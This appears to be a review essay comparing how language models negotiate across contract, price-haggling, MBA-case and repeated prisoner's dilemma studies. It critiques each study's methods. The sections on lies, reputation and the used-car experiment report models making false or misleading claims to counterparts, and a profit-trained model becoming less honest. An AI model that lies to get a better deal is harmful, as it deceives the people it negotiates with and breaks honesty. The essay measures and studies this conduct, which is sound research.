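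The prompts may have exaggerated these results. The buyer's instructions had a heading about its "private advantage", and the seller's had one about its "information disadvantage". All the models saw the same headings, so the headings alone can't explain why the models differed. But Qwen3-Max may be a soft seller partly because it responds more strongly to such a cue than the others do, in which case a neutral prompt would narrow the gap. None of the variations removed the headings.

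### Provider and capability

Liang and Xu measure the effect of provider by having two models swap the roles of buyer and seller. When GPT-5.2 sells to Gemini-3-Pro, the buyer gets 54.3 per cent. When the roles are swapped, the buyer gets 43.0 per cent, a swing of 11 points. The swings for the three pairs range from 7 to 18 points, about the same as the 17-point swing between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini.

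But a principal usually can't reverse a pairing. It chooses only its own model, and provider matters more when the other side's model is fixed. A firm selling to Gemini-3-Pro would keep 45.7 per cent if it used GPT-5.2 and 21.0 per cent if it used Qwen3-Max. A firm buying from GPT-5.2 would get 37.9 per cent if it used GPT-5.2 and 59.1 per cent if it used Qwen3-Max. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 gains 3 to 14 points, depending on the role and the opponent.

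This doesn't mean that capability is unimportant. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026) reports more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents allocated items, bargained over treaties and decided a shared budget. More capable models created more value together, and they also took more from weaker opponents. That counts against Shah and colleagues' conclusion, from four models, that better models don't negotiate better. But it is compatible with Liang and Xu's result. A sample of 30 models covers a wide range of ability, while three flagships are probably close enough in ability for differences in style to decide who gains. (Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably help in the larger sample, and in Liang and Xu's tests it made GPT-5.2 faster without clearly changing its share.)

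### Patience

Liang and Xu report that patience accounts for 90 per cent of the explained variance in the buyer's share across self-play negotiations. Their statistical model has four factors (the level of demand, who opens, patience and capability tier), which together explain 15.4 per cent of the total variance. Patience explains 13.8 per cent of the total, or 90 per cent of the explained part. The remaining variance, about 85 per cent of the total, comes from chance and from factors the statistical model leaves out.

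Provider is among the factors the analysis omits, though the published averages suggest that it would have explained much of the variation. The buyer's average share ranges from 40 to 71 per cent across the four patience settings and from 38 to 91 per cent across the nine models. The standard deviation is about 13 points for the three provider averages and about 11 for the four patience averages. This rough comparison gives no reason to think that patience explains more than provider does.

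Liang and Xu do rank patience above provider on another measure. Among the flagships, reversing which side is patient moved the buyer's share by about 35 points, much more than reversing a pairing did. But reversing patience changes the instructions on both sides, and a principal controls only one side's instructions. In self-play, cutting the buyer's δ from 0.9 to 0.7 made no difference to its share, and cutting it to 0.4 reduced its share by 11 points. Cutting the seller's δ to 0.4 reduced the seller's share by 19 points. These effects are large, but no larger than the effect of choosing a different flagship.

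Averaging over models also hides how differently they respond. With an impatient buyer and a patient seller, the equilibrium gives the buyer about 13 per cent of the surplus. Buyers averaged 23 per cent for OpenAI's models, 29 for Google's and 68 for Alibaba's Qwen models. Liang and Xu read the average across all nine models, 40 per cent, as a general pull towards equal division, but OpenAI's and Google's models moved most of the way to the equilibrium and the Qwen models hardly reacted. Similarly, when sellers thought that high demand was more likely, OpenAI's and Google's sellers kept more of the surplus, as they should, while the buyer's share stayed near 70 per cent for the Qwen models, whose style is stable partly because they respond so little to the situation.

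Because the principal writes the prompt, it can also give its agent a false level of patience. Liang and Xu compared three settings to find the best one when both sides' true δ was 0.9. As sellers, all nine models earned most on average with the true value. As buyers, five of the nine earned more when the prompt made them less patient than the principal was, and GPT-4o-mini gained $278 per negotiation. Some of these gains are probably luck, since picking the best of the three settings after the fact can't show a loss. The opponent's prompt also disclosed the same false value. Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when a principal keeps its patience private, as it normally would.

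### Taking away the messages

If a style lies in how a model talks, then it should disappear when the models can send only numbers. Liang and Xu repeated the whole self-play experiment that way:

| Model | Buyer's share with messages (%) | Buyer's share with numbers only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9 | 40.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8 | 64.1 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 53.9 | 50.2 |
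| Gemini-3-Flash | 51.4 | 45.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8 | 60.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7 | 50.0 |

The flagship models barely changed when they could not talk. Qwen3-Max still gave its buyer nine tenths of the surplus, so its bargaining style comes from its offers. The two smaller OpenAI models changed a great deal, and their sellers evidently did better when they could talk. Overall, the models reached slightly fewer agreements without talking and realised slightly less of the surplus (92.8 per cent instead of 95.4).

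Liang and Xu say that the order of the providers stays the same after this change, which is true for the flagships. But averaging the three models from each provider, as they do for the main result, gives 52 per cent for OpenAI, 46 for Google and 67 for Alibaba, which reverses the order of OpenAI and Google.

The provider averages can also shift with the retail price. When Liang and Xu doubled it to $120, which makes the surplus much larger, the buyer's share for OpenAI's models rose from 40 to 53 per cent. They didn't test this with the other providers. GPT-4o-mini again moved most, from 40 to 67, while GPT-5.2 went only from 38 to 41. When they removed all mention of patience from the prompts, the flagships' shares changed by less than 2 points. The flagships therefore had steady styles in this game, while the smaller models often didn't, so the evidence that GPT-5.2 favours the seller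 is much stronger than the evidence that OpenAI models in general do.

The models' messages also differed. A classifier flagged turns in which a model appealed to fairness while its private reasoning was only about its own gain. These made up 39 per cent of turns for OpenAI's models, 51 to 59 per cent for Alibaba's and 63 to 73 per cent for Google's. Nobody checked these labels against human judgement. If the labels are roughly right, appealing to fairness achieved little for Gemini-3-Pro, because its split changed by less than 4 points when it could no longer send messages.

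### Haggling over a price

Liang and Xu's contract game is a single, unusual test. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (Bianchi, Chia and colleagues, 2024) presents an older and simpler one, NegotiationArena, which has three games. In the first, a seller whose cost is 40 haggles with a buyer who would pay up to 60, and neither knows the other's limit. In the second, one player has $100 and the two must agree on a split or get nothing. In the third, each player has plenty of one resource and little of another, and they trade.

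The models of the time (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Claude 2) already bargained differently. When splitting the $100, the GPT models mostly opened by offering about half, while the Claude models offered either about half or about $10. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying 41 on average, although all the models sold about equally well. GPT-4 also tended to split the difference, which could lead it to offer far too much. When Bianchi and colleagues gave a GPT-4 buyer a limit roughly ten times the seller's cost, it responded to the seller's first price with a higher offer in 41 per cent of games.

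Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, ran the same games with six newer models and found that better reasoning had not made them bargain alike. In the price game, where each model played 120 times in each role, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than its opponents as buyer and as seller. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was the second-best seller but a poor buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini was weak in both roles. When splitting $100 with GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept $83 on average. The Claude result is the most relevant to the question of style because it is a second case, from another provider and in another game, of a model that is strong in one role and weak in the other, although its pattern is the opposite of Qwen3-Max's.

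Ríos and colleagues then varied the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits from 10 to 90 in self-play. The seller did better when the gap was small and the buyer when it was large. Buyer and seller did equally well at a gap of about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ríos and colleagues suggest that Gemini values the object more highly when it is selling. A simpler explanation is that a seller who doesn't know the buyer's limit may just add a customary margin to its cost, and Gemini's margin may be bigger than Claude's. Equal gains put the price halfway between the limits, so at those gaps Claude was selling for about 25 above cost and Gemini for about 32.

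In 2024, most buyers did better than sellers when the limits were 40 and 60. With a gap of the same size, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro favoured the seller, so the earlier finding that language models buy better than they sell no longer held.

### Anchoring

Opening prices predicted final prices in both generations. Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 for GPT-4 (1 would mean that the opening and final prices came in exactly the same order). Ríos and colleagues found 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and conclude that better reasoning hasn't removed the anchoring bias. Cosentino and colleagues found a similar result in their car sale.

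The correlations don't show that the opening price affects the final price. A seller with a higher cost will both open and settle higher, even if the opening has no effect. The newer figures have a further problem, because Ríos and colleagues express each price as its position between the two limits, which vary from game to game. Suppose that a seller always opens at 50 and settles at 45. The opening never varies, so it can't be moving the final price. But both prices sit higher in the range when the limits are low, and lower when the limits are high, so the rescaled figures will be strongly correlated anyway. This is plausible, because Ríos and colleagues also found that sellers with quite different costs kept opening at 50 or another multiple of five.

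To measure how much an opening offer affects the final deal, an experimenter would have to set the opening at random and keep everything else fixed. Until someone does that with these models, it is safer to say only that they open at predictable round numbers and settle near them. An opponent could exploit the predictable openings whether or not anchoring explains the settlements.

### Choosing a model as a move in a game

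Ríos and colleagues say that each model has its own "strategic equilibrium". They use the term loosely, since they didn't test its defining condition, that nobody could do better by changing strategy. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues did test for this in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They treat the choice of negotiator as a move in a larger game, or meta-game. Each principal picks a model to bargain for it, and the average results are the payoffs. In an equilibrium of the meta-game, no principal would gain by switching to another model.

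Leaving aside the cost of delay, Liang and Xu report that a firm buying from a GPT-5.2 seller earns $607 if it uses GPT-5.2 itself, $845 if it uses Gemini-3-Pro and $918 if it uses Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max is also the most profitable buyer against the other two sellers, so it is the buying firm's best choice whichever model the seller uses. Against a Qwen3-Max buyer, a selling firm earns $616 with GPT-5.2, $587 with Gemini-3-Pro and $131 with Qwen3-Max. The equilibrium is therefore a Qwen3-Max buyer and a GPT-5.2 seller, although the $29 difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Pro as sellers could easily be chance.

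In Smithline and colleagues' own game, two sides divide a set of items that they value differently. They compared nine language models with simple hand-written strategies and agents trained by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o achieved the best combination of total value and fairness (measured by whether either side would rather have had the other's items) and were the hardest to exploit. The Gemini and Claude models had systematic weaknesses against a rigid strategy called Tough.

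This result is compatible with Gemini 2.5 Pro's dominance in the price game, because the tasks and measures differ. A model can take a great deal from other language models and still give way to a program that doesn't concede. An equilibrium also applies only to the negotiators included in the comparison. If Smithline and colleagues had left out Tough, a strategy much simpler than any language model, the weaknesses in Gemini and Claude would have been harder to see.

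## Business-school negotiation cases and comparison with people

In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues, a largely Yale team, had language models negotiate cases taken from MBA teaching. The models negotiated with copies of themselves, with each other, and with students who were finishing a negotiation course. People may expose weaknesses that models don't find in each other. PieArena also covers more than price, as most real contracts do.

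### The cases and the models

Each side gets private instructions, and the two exchange messages for at most six rounds. The cases are:

- **SnyderMed and Hire Talent:** a recruiter and a candidate settle a job offer, including salary, bonus, start date, location and benefits.
- **IP License:** an inventor licenses an invention to a firm for an upfront payment and a bonus, which the firm pays only if a regulator approves the invention.
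- **Service Quote and Main Street:** the two sides haggle over one price, for a contractor's job or a small property.
- **Site Purchase:** the buyer wants to use a site freely and the seller insists on keeping its current use, so no deal is possible.

In the licence case, the inventor and the firm can both gain because they disagree about how likely approval is. If the inventor thinks it is 60 per cent likely and the firm thinks it is 10 per cent likely, a $1 million bonus for approval is worth $600,000 to the inventor, but the firm expects it to cost only $100,000. Replacing some of the upfront payment with a bonus therefore leaves both sides better off by their own estimates.

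Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models, of which 232 responded reliably. In Site Purchase, 149 of those walked away in all six attempts. Only 20 of the 149 then reached a valid deal in all six attempts at SnyderMed, meaning that both sides recorded the same terms and the deal obeyed the case's rules and beat both sides' alternatives. The researchers removed near-duplicates and impractical models and added new releases, which left 13. The screening required only a valid deal, not a good one, but it still made the 13 an unusually competent group, so the differences between them are less likely to be plain failures at the task.

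### Joint value in self-play

In SnyderMed, 23 pairs of students realised an average of 0.874 of the largest possible surplus. Three models did significantly better when negotiating with copies of themselves: GPT-5 (0.960), Gemini-3-Pro (0.953) and Grok-4 (0.943). Six did significantly worse, including Claude Opus 4.5 (0.800) and Gemini-2.5-Flash (0.754).

Zhu and colleagues then gave the models planning aids. Before each message, the model privately summarised the offers so far and guessed the other side's priorities, then wrote a plan for the round. With these aids, no model did significantly worse than the students and five did significantly better. The range across models shrank from 0.754–0.960 to 0.860–0.970.

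But these averages leave out every negotiation that ended without a valid agreement, and such failures became more common with the aids. The models completed 240 of 260 negotiations without them and 222 with them. PieArena's own rules score a failure as zero, and applying that rule here changes the result:

| Model | Value per deal | Deals in 20 attempts | Value per attempt | Value per deal, with aids | Deals in 20 attempts, with aids | Value per attempt, with aids |
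|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 19 | 0.91 | 0.970 | 19 | 0.92 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.953 | 20 | 0.95 | 0.948 | 18 | 0.85 |
| Grok-3 | 0.854 | 19 | 0.81 | 0.962 | 15 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.903 | 20 | 0.90 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.754 | 20 | 0.75 | 0.860 | 12 | 0.52 |

Averaged over all 13 models, the value per attempt was 0.79 without the aids and 0.78 with them, because the aids led to better deals but fewer of them. Some of the failures may be clerical, since a negotiation also fails if the two copies record different terms, though a principal would still have no usable contract.

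Claude Opus 4.5 gained most clearly from the aids. Without them, its copies settled very close to 0.80 almost every time. With them, it found much better deals and completed all 20, so 0.80 wasn't the limit of its ability. Its low score seems to have come partly from a habit of stopping at an acceptable package. The aids also include instructions to open high and trade minor issues for major ones, so some narrowing between models is to be expected if their differences were habits that instructions can override. GPT-5 had little to gain because it was already near the maximum.

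### Ranking the models

PieArena's skill scores come from the surplus shares in a round-robin tournament. It covered Hire Talent, IP License and Service Quote, with 2,808 negotiations without planning aids and as many with them. If model A has the case's first role and model B the second, A's expected share is:

*expected share* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

*z* = (A's skill − B's skill) ± first-speaker effect + role effect

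The sign is plus if A speaks first and minus if B does. When the terms cancel out, *z* is 0 and the expected share is 50 per cent.

Suppose GPT-5 (skill 0.222) is the recruiter in Hire Talent and speaks first, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (skill −0.269) is the candidate. The first-speaker effect is −0.109 and the recruiter's role effect is 0.099. So *z* = 0.222 + 0.269 − 0.109 + 0.099 = 0.481, and GPT-5 should get 62 per cent. If Claude speaks first instead, *z* rises to 0.699 and GPT-5 should get 67 per cent.

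Speaking first is therefore a slight disadvantage. This is consistent with the earlier finding that opening prices predict final prices, because the first message does not have to contain a price.

The formula gives an average, and individual negotiations vary widely around it. In Hire Talent, the standard deviation is about 27 percentage points, more than twice GPT-5's expected advantage over an even split. A principal negotiating a single job offer could easily do worse with the better model.

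The table gives the skill scores without planning aids, measured relative to Gemini-2.5-Flash, and each model's rank in the three cases.

| Model | Skill (95% interval) | Hire Talent rank | IP License rank | Service Quote rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.22 (0.13 to 0.32) | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 0.13 (0.04 to 0.22) | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.01 (−0.08 to 0.10) | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 (reference) | 10 | 4 | 6 |
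| Grok-3 | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Grok-4 | −0.01 (−0.10 to 0.08) | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | −0.02 (−0.12 to 0.07) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.04 (−0.14 to 0.05) | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.07 (−0.16 to 0.03) | 8 | 11 | 4 |
| Grok-3-Mini | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.08) | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.27 (−0.36 to −0.18) | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| o4-mini-high | −0.28 (−0.38 to −0.19) | 13 | 13 | 8 |
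| ERNIE-4.5 | −0.36 (−0.46 to −0.26) | 7 | 12 | 13 |

Only GPT-5 and Grok-4.1-Fast are clearly better than Gemini-2.5-Flash, and only the four lowest-ranked models are clearly worse. The other models are not clearly different from it. The skill score excludes failed negotiations because they produce no surplus to share. GPT-5 closed 96 per cent of its negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 84 per cent, so the scores understate the practical gap between them.

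The last three columns are evidence against a general negotiating skill. Ranks in Hire Talent and Service Quote have a correlation of about −0.1, so doing well in one does not predict doing well in the other. Both Claude models do well when negotiating job offers and badly when negotiating a single price. The overall score hides this, probably because the Hire Talent results are so noisy that the statistical method gives them little weight. By plain average share, Gemini-3-Pro comes third instead of seventh.

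Claude Opus 4.5's poor rank on price also contrasts with the scripted tests, where its successor, Opus 4.6, came first on price alone. Opus 4.6 may haggle better, or a firm style may work better against a program than against other models.

When both sides used the planning aids in cross-play, the gap between the highest and lowest skill scores grew from 0.58 to 0.68, and GPT-5 stayed first. Better planning helps two negotiators find a larger surplus, but when both have it, neither gains an obvious advantage in dividing it. The models' differences in value claiming were therefore harder to remove than their differences in value creation.

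In December 2026 Yale University announced an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models. According to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026), the announcement named neither the models nor the winner, so it can't confirm or correct this ranking.

### Models against trained students

In the Main Street case, students sold a property to GPT-5, with $200,000 of surplus at stake. In a balanced sample of 68 deals, GPT-5 got 60 per cent of the surplus and the students got 40 per cent. GPT-5 did significantly better than the students with and without planning aids.

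Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 outperformed the students, but the students were always the sellers in Main Street, so GPT-5 may have bargained better or may just have had the easier side. Role alone can produce a gap this large. In Service Quote, the other price case, two equally skilled models would split the surplus 62 to 38 because of their roles. The students' incentives may also have mattered, because any student who completed a deal, whatever the price, could enter a $200 prize draw.

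Hire Talent is a fairer comparison, since students played both roles and had just had a lesson on negotiations with several issues. In 40 deals against GPT-5 with planning aids, the students got 54 per cent of the surplus, with an interval from 45 to 63. This is consistent with equal ability and rules out a large advantage for GPT-5, though the students may have had a modest one.

### People, models and a program in the same trading game

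The students negotiated directly with a model, but in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people and models play the same game separately, which shows more about how their styles differ. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player has private values between $0.10 and $1.00 for the other colours. Players take turns proposing a trade, and the other two accept or reject it. They can't send messages.

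Suppose two players both value green chips at $0.50, but the first values blue chips at $0.20 and the second at $0.90. If the first player trades a blue chip for a green one, the first gains $0.30 and the second gains $0.40. Because the values are private, the players have to find such trades by trial and error.

The researchers paid 216 people according to their gains, then replayed the same starting positions with separate groups of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent is a program that assigns a probability to each set of values the others might have. It drops the sets that an acceptance or rejection rules out, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

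With three colours, people realised 59 per cent of the possible gains and GPT-4o 62 per cent. Across the versions of the game, Gemini 1.5 Pro realised 42 to 45 per cent and the Bayesian agents 74 to 80 per cent. Despite their similar totals, people and GPT-4o traded differently. People mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, while GPT-4o often offered more than it asked for, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other copies usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and the others often refused.

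GPT-4o's group lost little through its generosity, because whatever one copy gave away another copy received. GPT-4o would probably have lost a lot by being as generous to a Bayesian agent, but Qian and colleagues never mixed the groups. Both language models date from 2024, and GPT-5's results against the students don't suggest that newer models are as generous.

### Lies, accuracy and reputation

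PieArena also measures how the models behaved during the negotiations. GPT-5 read each transcript and both sides' private instructions, then counted lies. A lie was a false statement presented as fact, such as an invented order from a boss or a wrong figure for the speaker's own limit. Vague remarks, opinions and arithmetic mistakes didn't count. GPT-5.2 separately rated each negotiator from 0 to 100 as a partner for repeat business, based on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct.

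The table covers eight of the 13 models, tested without planning aids. Accuracy is how often a model correctly worked out the value of its own deal.

| Model | Lies per 100 messages | Job and licence cases only | Price case only | Accuracy (%) | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 40 | 48 | 24 | 94.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 34 | 33 | 35 | 100.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32 | 23 | 50 | 80.0 | 61.8 |
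| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 23 | 36 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 20 | 29 | 99.6 | 64.1 |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 18 | 16 | 23 | 80.0 | 60.5 |
| Grok-3 | 16 | 8 | 35 | 15.3 | 59.1 |
| Grok-4 | 11 | 7 | 21 | 93.5 | 61.2 |

Most models lied more when price was the only issue being negotiated. Zhu and colleagues suggest that haggling over price gives negotiators more chances to make claims that nobody can check, about costs or rival quotes. o4-mini-high changed the most, rising from 6 to 47 lies per 100 messages, while Gemini-3-Pro lied less. So a model's lie rate in one kind of negotiation is a poor guide to its rate in another.

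The models that lied most also had some of the best reputations. The reputation judge saw the transcript but not the private instructions, much as a real counterpart would, so unnoticed lies did not hurt a model's reputation.

Models that calculated their payoffs more accurately did not always get a larger share of the surplus. In the job and licence cases, Grok-3 got half the surplus in its deals although it rarely computed its own payoff correctly, while the much more accurate o4-mini-high got 37 per cent. Nearly all deals stayed within the models' limits, but only 95 per cent of ERNIE-4.5's did. The two Claude models often added explanations to the final contract form, and only 68 per cent of Opus 4.5's forms and 62 per cent of Sonnet 4.5's followed the required format.

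### How reliable the lie counts are

Two people scored 96 transcripts to check the judges. Their lie counts correlated at 0.64 with each other, and GPT-5's counts correlated at 0.76 with their average. Zhu and colleagues chose GPT-5 because it scored highest of eight candidate judges on this sample, so the 0.76 probably overstates its agreement with people a little. The eight judges agreed only weakly with each other on lies, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

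Some judges also treated their own provider's models differently. The GPT judges counted about six more lies per 100 messages from GPT models than other judges did, while the Grok and Claude judges were more lenient with their own. Removing the scores judges gave to their own provider's models moved no model by more than two ranks. The difference between Grok-4 and Gemini-3-Pro is large enough to hold despite these problems, but the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is too small to rank them reliably.

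### Whether lying pays

Lying more than the opponent was associated with a slightly larger share of the surplus. Across 3,270 job and licence deals, one extra lie per message corresponded to 3.2 more percentage points. That is a very large difference in lying, and a typical difference corresponded to about 1.9 points. The analysis controlled for which models were negotiating, so the result isn't merely due to strong models lying more. But a model may lie more when it is already bargaining harder, and the harder bargaining may be what increases its share. A better reputation was associated with a smaller share, by a similar amount, perhaps because the judge rated models more highly for making concessions.

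An experiment that varied what each side knew gives another reason to doubt that deception is very profitable. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had five models trade cheap goods with copies of themselves. Each side knew its own price limit. In some conditions, one side also knew its opponent's limit, while the opponent knew only a range of possible limits for the better-informed side. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum lay between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum between $2.10 and $3.00. In theory, the better-informed side should get most of the surplus.

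With all five models, the uninformed side got more of the surplus, at 58 to 70 per cent for uninformed buyers and 62 to 68 per cent for uninformed sellers. In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened with a price beyond the other side's limit. For example, a buyer who doesn't know that the seller's minimum is $1.80 may open at $1.30, and the two negotiate up from there. The informed side opened more modestly and conceded more. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 negotiate without messages, the uninformed buyer lost about half of its advantage and the uninformed seller kept nearly all of its own, so most of the effect came from the offers.

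The informed agents weren't honest, either. They scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful), where 1 means misleading but technically true. PieArena wouldn't count such statements as lies. The uninformed agents tended to believe what the other side wrote, scoring 2.3 to 2.7 out of 4 for credulity, but they came out ahead because they still asked for more. GPT-5.2 and a second judge, GLM 5.2, both rated Claude Opus 4.7 the least honest of the five models but disagreed about the order of the others.

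The reversal may depend on the design. The buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a bold opening never carried the risk of pursuing an impossible deal. An untrained Qwen3-8B also didn't show the effect.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to maximise its own profit, without rewarding honesty or deception. When they trained it as a buyer against an untrained seller, its honesty score fell by 0.35 and, in the condition used for training, the price moved in its favour by 45 per cent of the surplus. When they trained it as a seller, its honesty score fell by up to 0.72, and in one version the average price was so high that the buyer lost money. When they trained both sides together, honesty fell again and the two sides closed fewer deals, so together they created less value than before training.

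## Cooperation and retaliation in repeated games

In most of the negotiations so far, each deal stood alone, so a model that lied or pushed too hard faced no later retaliation. A supplier and a customer usually meet again, so each can punish the other for how the last deal went. Researchers study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players play the game from the first section many times and can see all past moves. The payoffs are unchanged. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

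Whether cooperation scores more than defection depends on how likely the game is to continue. Suppose the match ends after each round with probability *p*, so that it lasts 1/*p* rounds on average. The opponent plays Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good. A player who always cooperates scores 3/*p* points on average. A player who always defects scores 5 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 4 + 1/*p*. Cooperation is therefore better when *p* is below 50 per cent. If *p* is 10 per cent, cooperation scores 30 points and defection 14, but if *p* is 75 per cent, cooperation scores 4 and defection 5.3.

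### Strategic fingerprints

A model's overall cooperation rate depends heavily on its opponents, since even a friendly model will defect often against constant defectors. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, therefore describe each player by four probabilities, which they call its strategic fingerprint. Each is the probability that the player cooperates (C) after one of the four possible results of the previous round, with the player's own move written first:

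- P(C|CC), after both cooperated
- P(C|CD), after it cooperated and the opponent defected
- P(C|DC), after it defected and the opponent cooperated
- P(C|DD), after both defected

If a model was exploited 200 times and cooperated in the next round 30 times, its P(C|CD) is 0.15.

Small differences in these numbers can matter a great deal. Tit for Tat, the best-known strategy for this game, cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, so its fingerprint is (1, 0, 1, 0). Generous Tit for Tat forgives one defection in ten, so its fingerprint is (1, 0.1, 1, 0.1). Suppose two Tit for Tat players are cooperating and one defects once, perhaps by mistake. In the next round, the victim copies the defection while the offender copies the victim's earlier cooperation. They then take turns defecting for the rest of the match, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3.

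When two Generous players meet, the one who has just been exploited has a one in ten chance of cooperating anyway. The other is about to cooperate too, so forgiving once restores the full 3 points. This takes ten rounds on average, and cooperation then lasts until the next mistake.

The table gives the fingerprints of three language models that Payne and Alloui-Cros tested together. The last column applies the same reasoning to two copies of each model and shows how many rounds the copies would need, on average, before both cooperate again after a single defection. Payne and Alloui-Cros don't calculate these averages.

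| Model | P(C\|CC) | P(C\|CD) | P(C\|DC) | P(C\|DD) | Rounds to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.987 | 0.626 | 0.647 | 0.397 | 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.996 | 0.473 | 0.323 | 0.163 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.992 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.151 | 49 |

All three models almost always cooperate as long as neither player defects. After one defection between two copies of Claude, the victim cooperates in the next round with probability 0.626 and the defector with probability 0.647, so the chance that both cooperate is 41 per cent. For two copies of Gemini, it is 1.4 per cent. Since the matches lasted about ten rounds, one defection between two copies of Gemini would usually end mutual cooperation for the rest of the match.

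The calculation assumes that a model's move depends only on the last round, which probably overstates how persistently Gemini retaliates. Many of the defections in the data came from a program that moves at random, and a model may be more likely to resume cooperating after a defection if its partner had cooperated for many rounds before.

### Tournaments with an uncertain end

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran seven tournaments, in which the models made almost 32,000 moves and gave a written reason for each. Six of the tournaments had 24 players, made up of two copies each of ten classic programs, one OpenAI model and one Google model. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player played every other player, and then each strategy's number of copies grew or shrank with the square of its score relative to the average. A score 10 per cent above average meant 21 per cent more copies before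 rounding. The prompt included the payoffs, the past moves and the chance that the match would end after each round.

The older pair of models was GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair was GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Models and chance of ending | Google model's cooperation (%) | OpenAI model's cooperation (%) | Google copies in last phase | OpenAI copies in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
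| Older, 10% | 63 | 81 | 2 | 2 |
| Older, 25% | 47 | 80 | 2 | 2 |
| Newer, 10% | 85 | 88 | 2 | 3 |
| Newer, 25% | 77 | 87 | 2 | 2 |
| Newer, 75% | 2 | 96 | 16 | 0 |
| Newer, 10%, with a random player added each phase | 84 | 87 | 3 | 2 |

The models differed most when the chance of the game ending was 75 per cent, where defection is the better choice. Gemini 2.5 Flash defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o-mini cooperated more than ever and had disappeared by the third phase. One of its written explanations mentioned the 75 per cent chance but still chose cooperation, to build trust in case the game went on. By the end, the only survivor besides Gemini was a program that opens by defecting, so nearly all the players were defecting and earning only about 1 point a round.

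A wider range of strategies did well in longer matches. When each round had a 10 per cent chance of being the last, GPT-4o-mini gained a copy and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't, although a program that guesses its opponent's strategy and plays the best reply did much better than either. The seventh tournament began with four copies each of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, alongside that program and a random player. Gemini ended with six copies, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three. Claude was the most forgiving of the three, so forgiveness alone can't explain why GPT-4o-mini did worst.

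These population results are fragile because each tournament ran only once. Payne and Alloui-Cros call a 25 per cent chance of a match ending an "equilibrium sweet spot" because no strategy in the newer models' tournament gained or lost a copy. But a strategy with two copies needs a score about 12 per cent above average to round up to three, so rounding may have hidden differences in their scores.

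The cooperation rates are more reliable, because most of them are based on thousands of moves. The later release of Gemini 2.5 Flash, about a year after GPT-4o-mini, probably does not explain its better judgement, because the older pair differed in the same way. Gemini 1.5 Flash also cooperated less than its OpenAI counterpart and reduced its cooperation when matches became shorter.

The fingerprints varied more between tournaments than the name suggests. GPT-4o-mini forgave an exploiter 16 per cent of the time in the first tournament for the newer models and 47 per cent of the time in the seventh, although the prompt and the chance of the game ending were the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 3 to 9 per cent. The rates depended on the other players, but the OpenAI model was the more forgiving of the two in every tournament. The flagships' surplus shares in Liang and Xu's contract game followed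 much the same pattern.

### More recent models

These descriptions apply to models from 2023 to 2025. Affonso tested two of the same models in ten-round games and found the same order, with GPT-4o-mini cooperating 50 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 29 per cent. The order was reversed for their successors, GPT-5 Mini (6 per cent) and Gemini 3 Flash (57 per cent).

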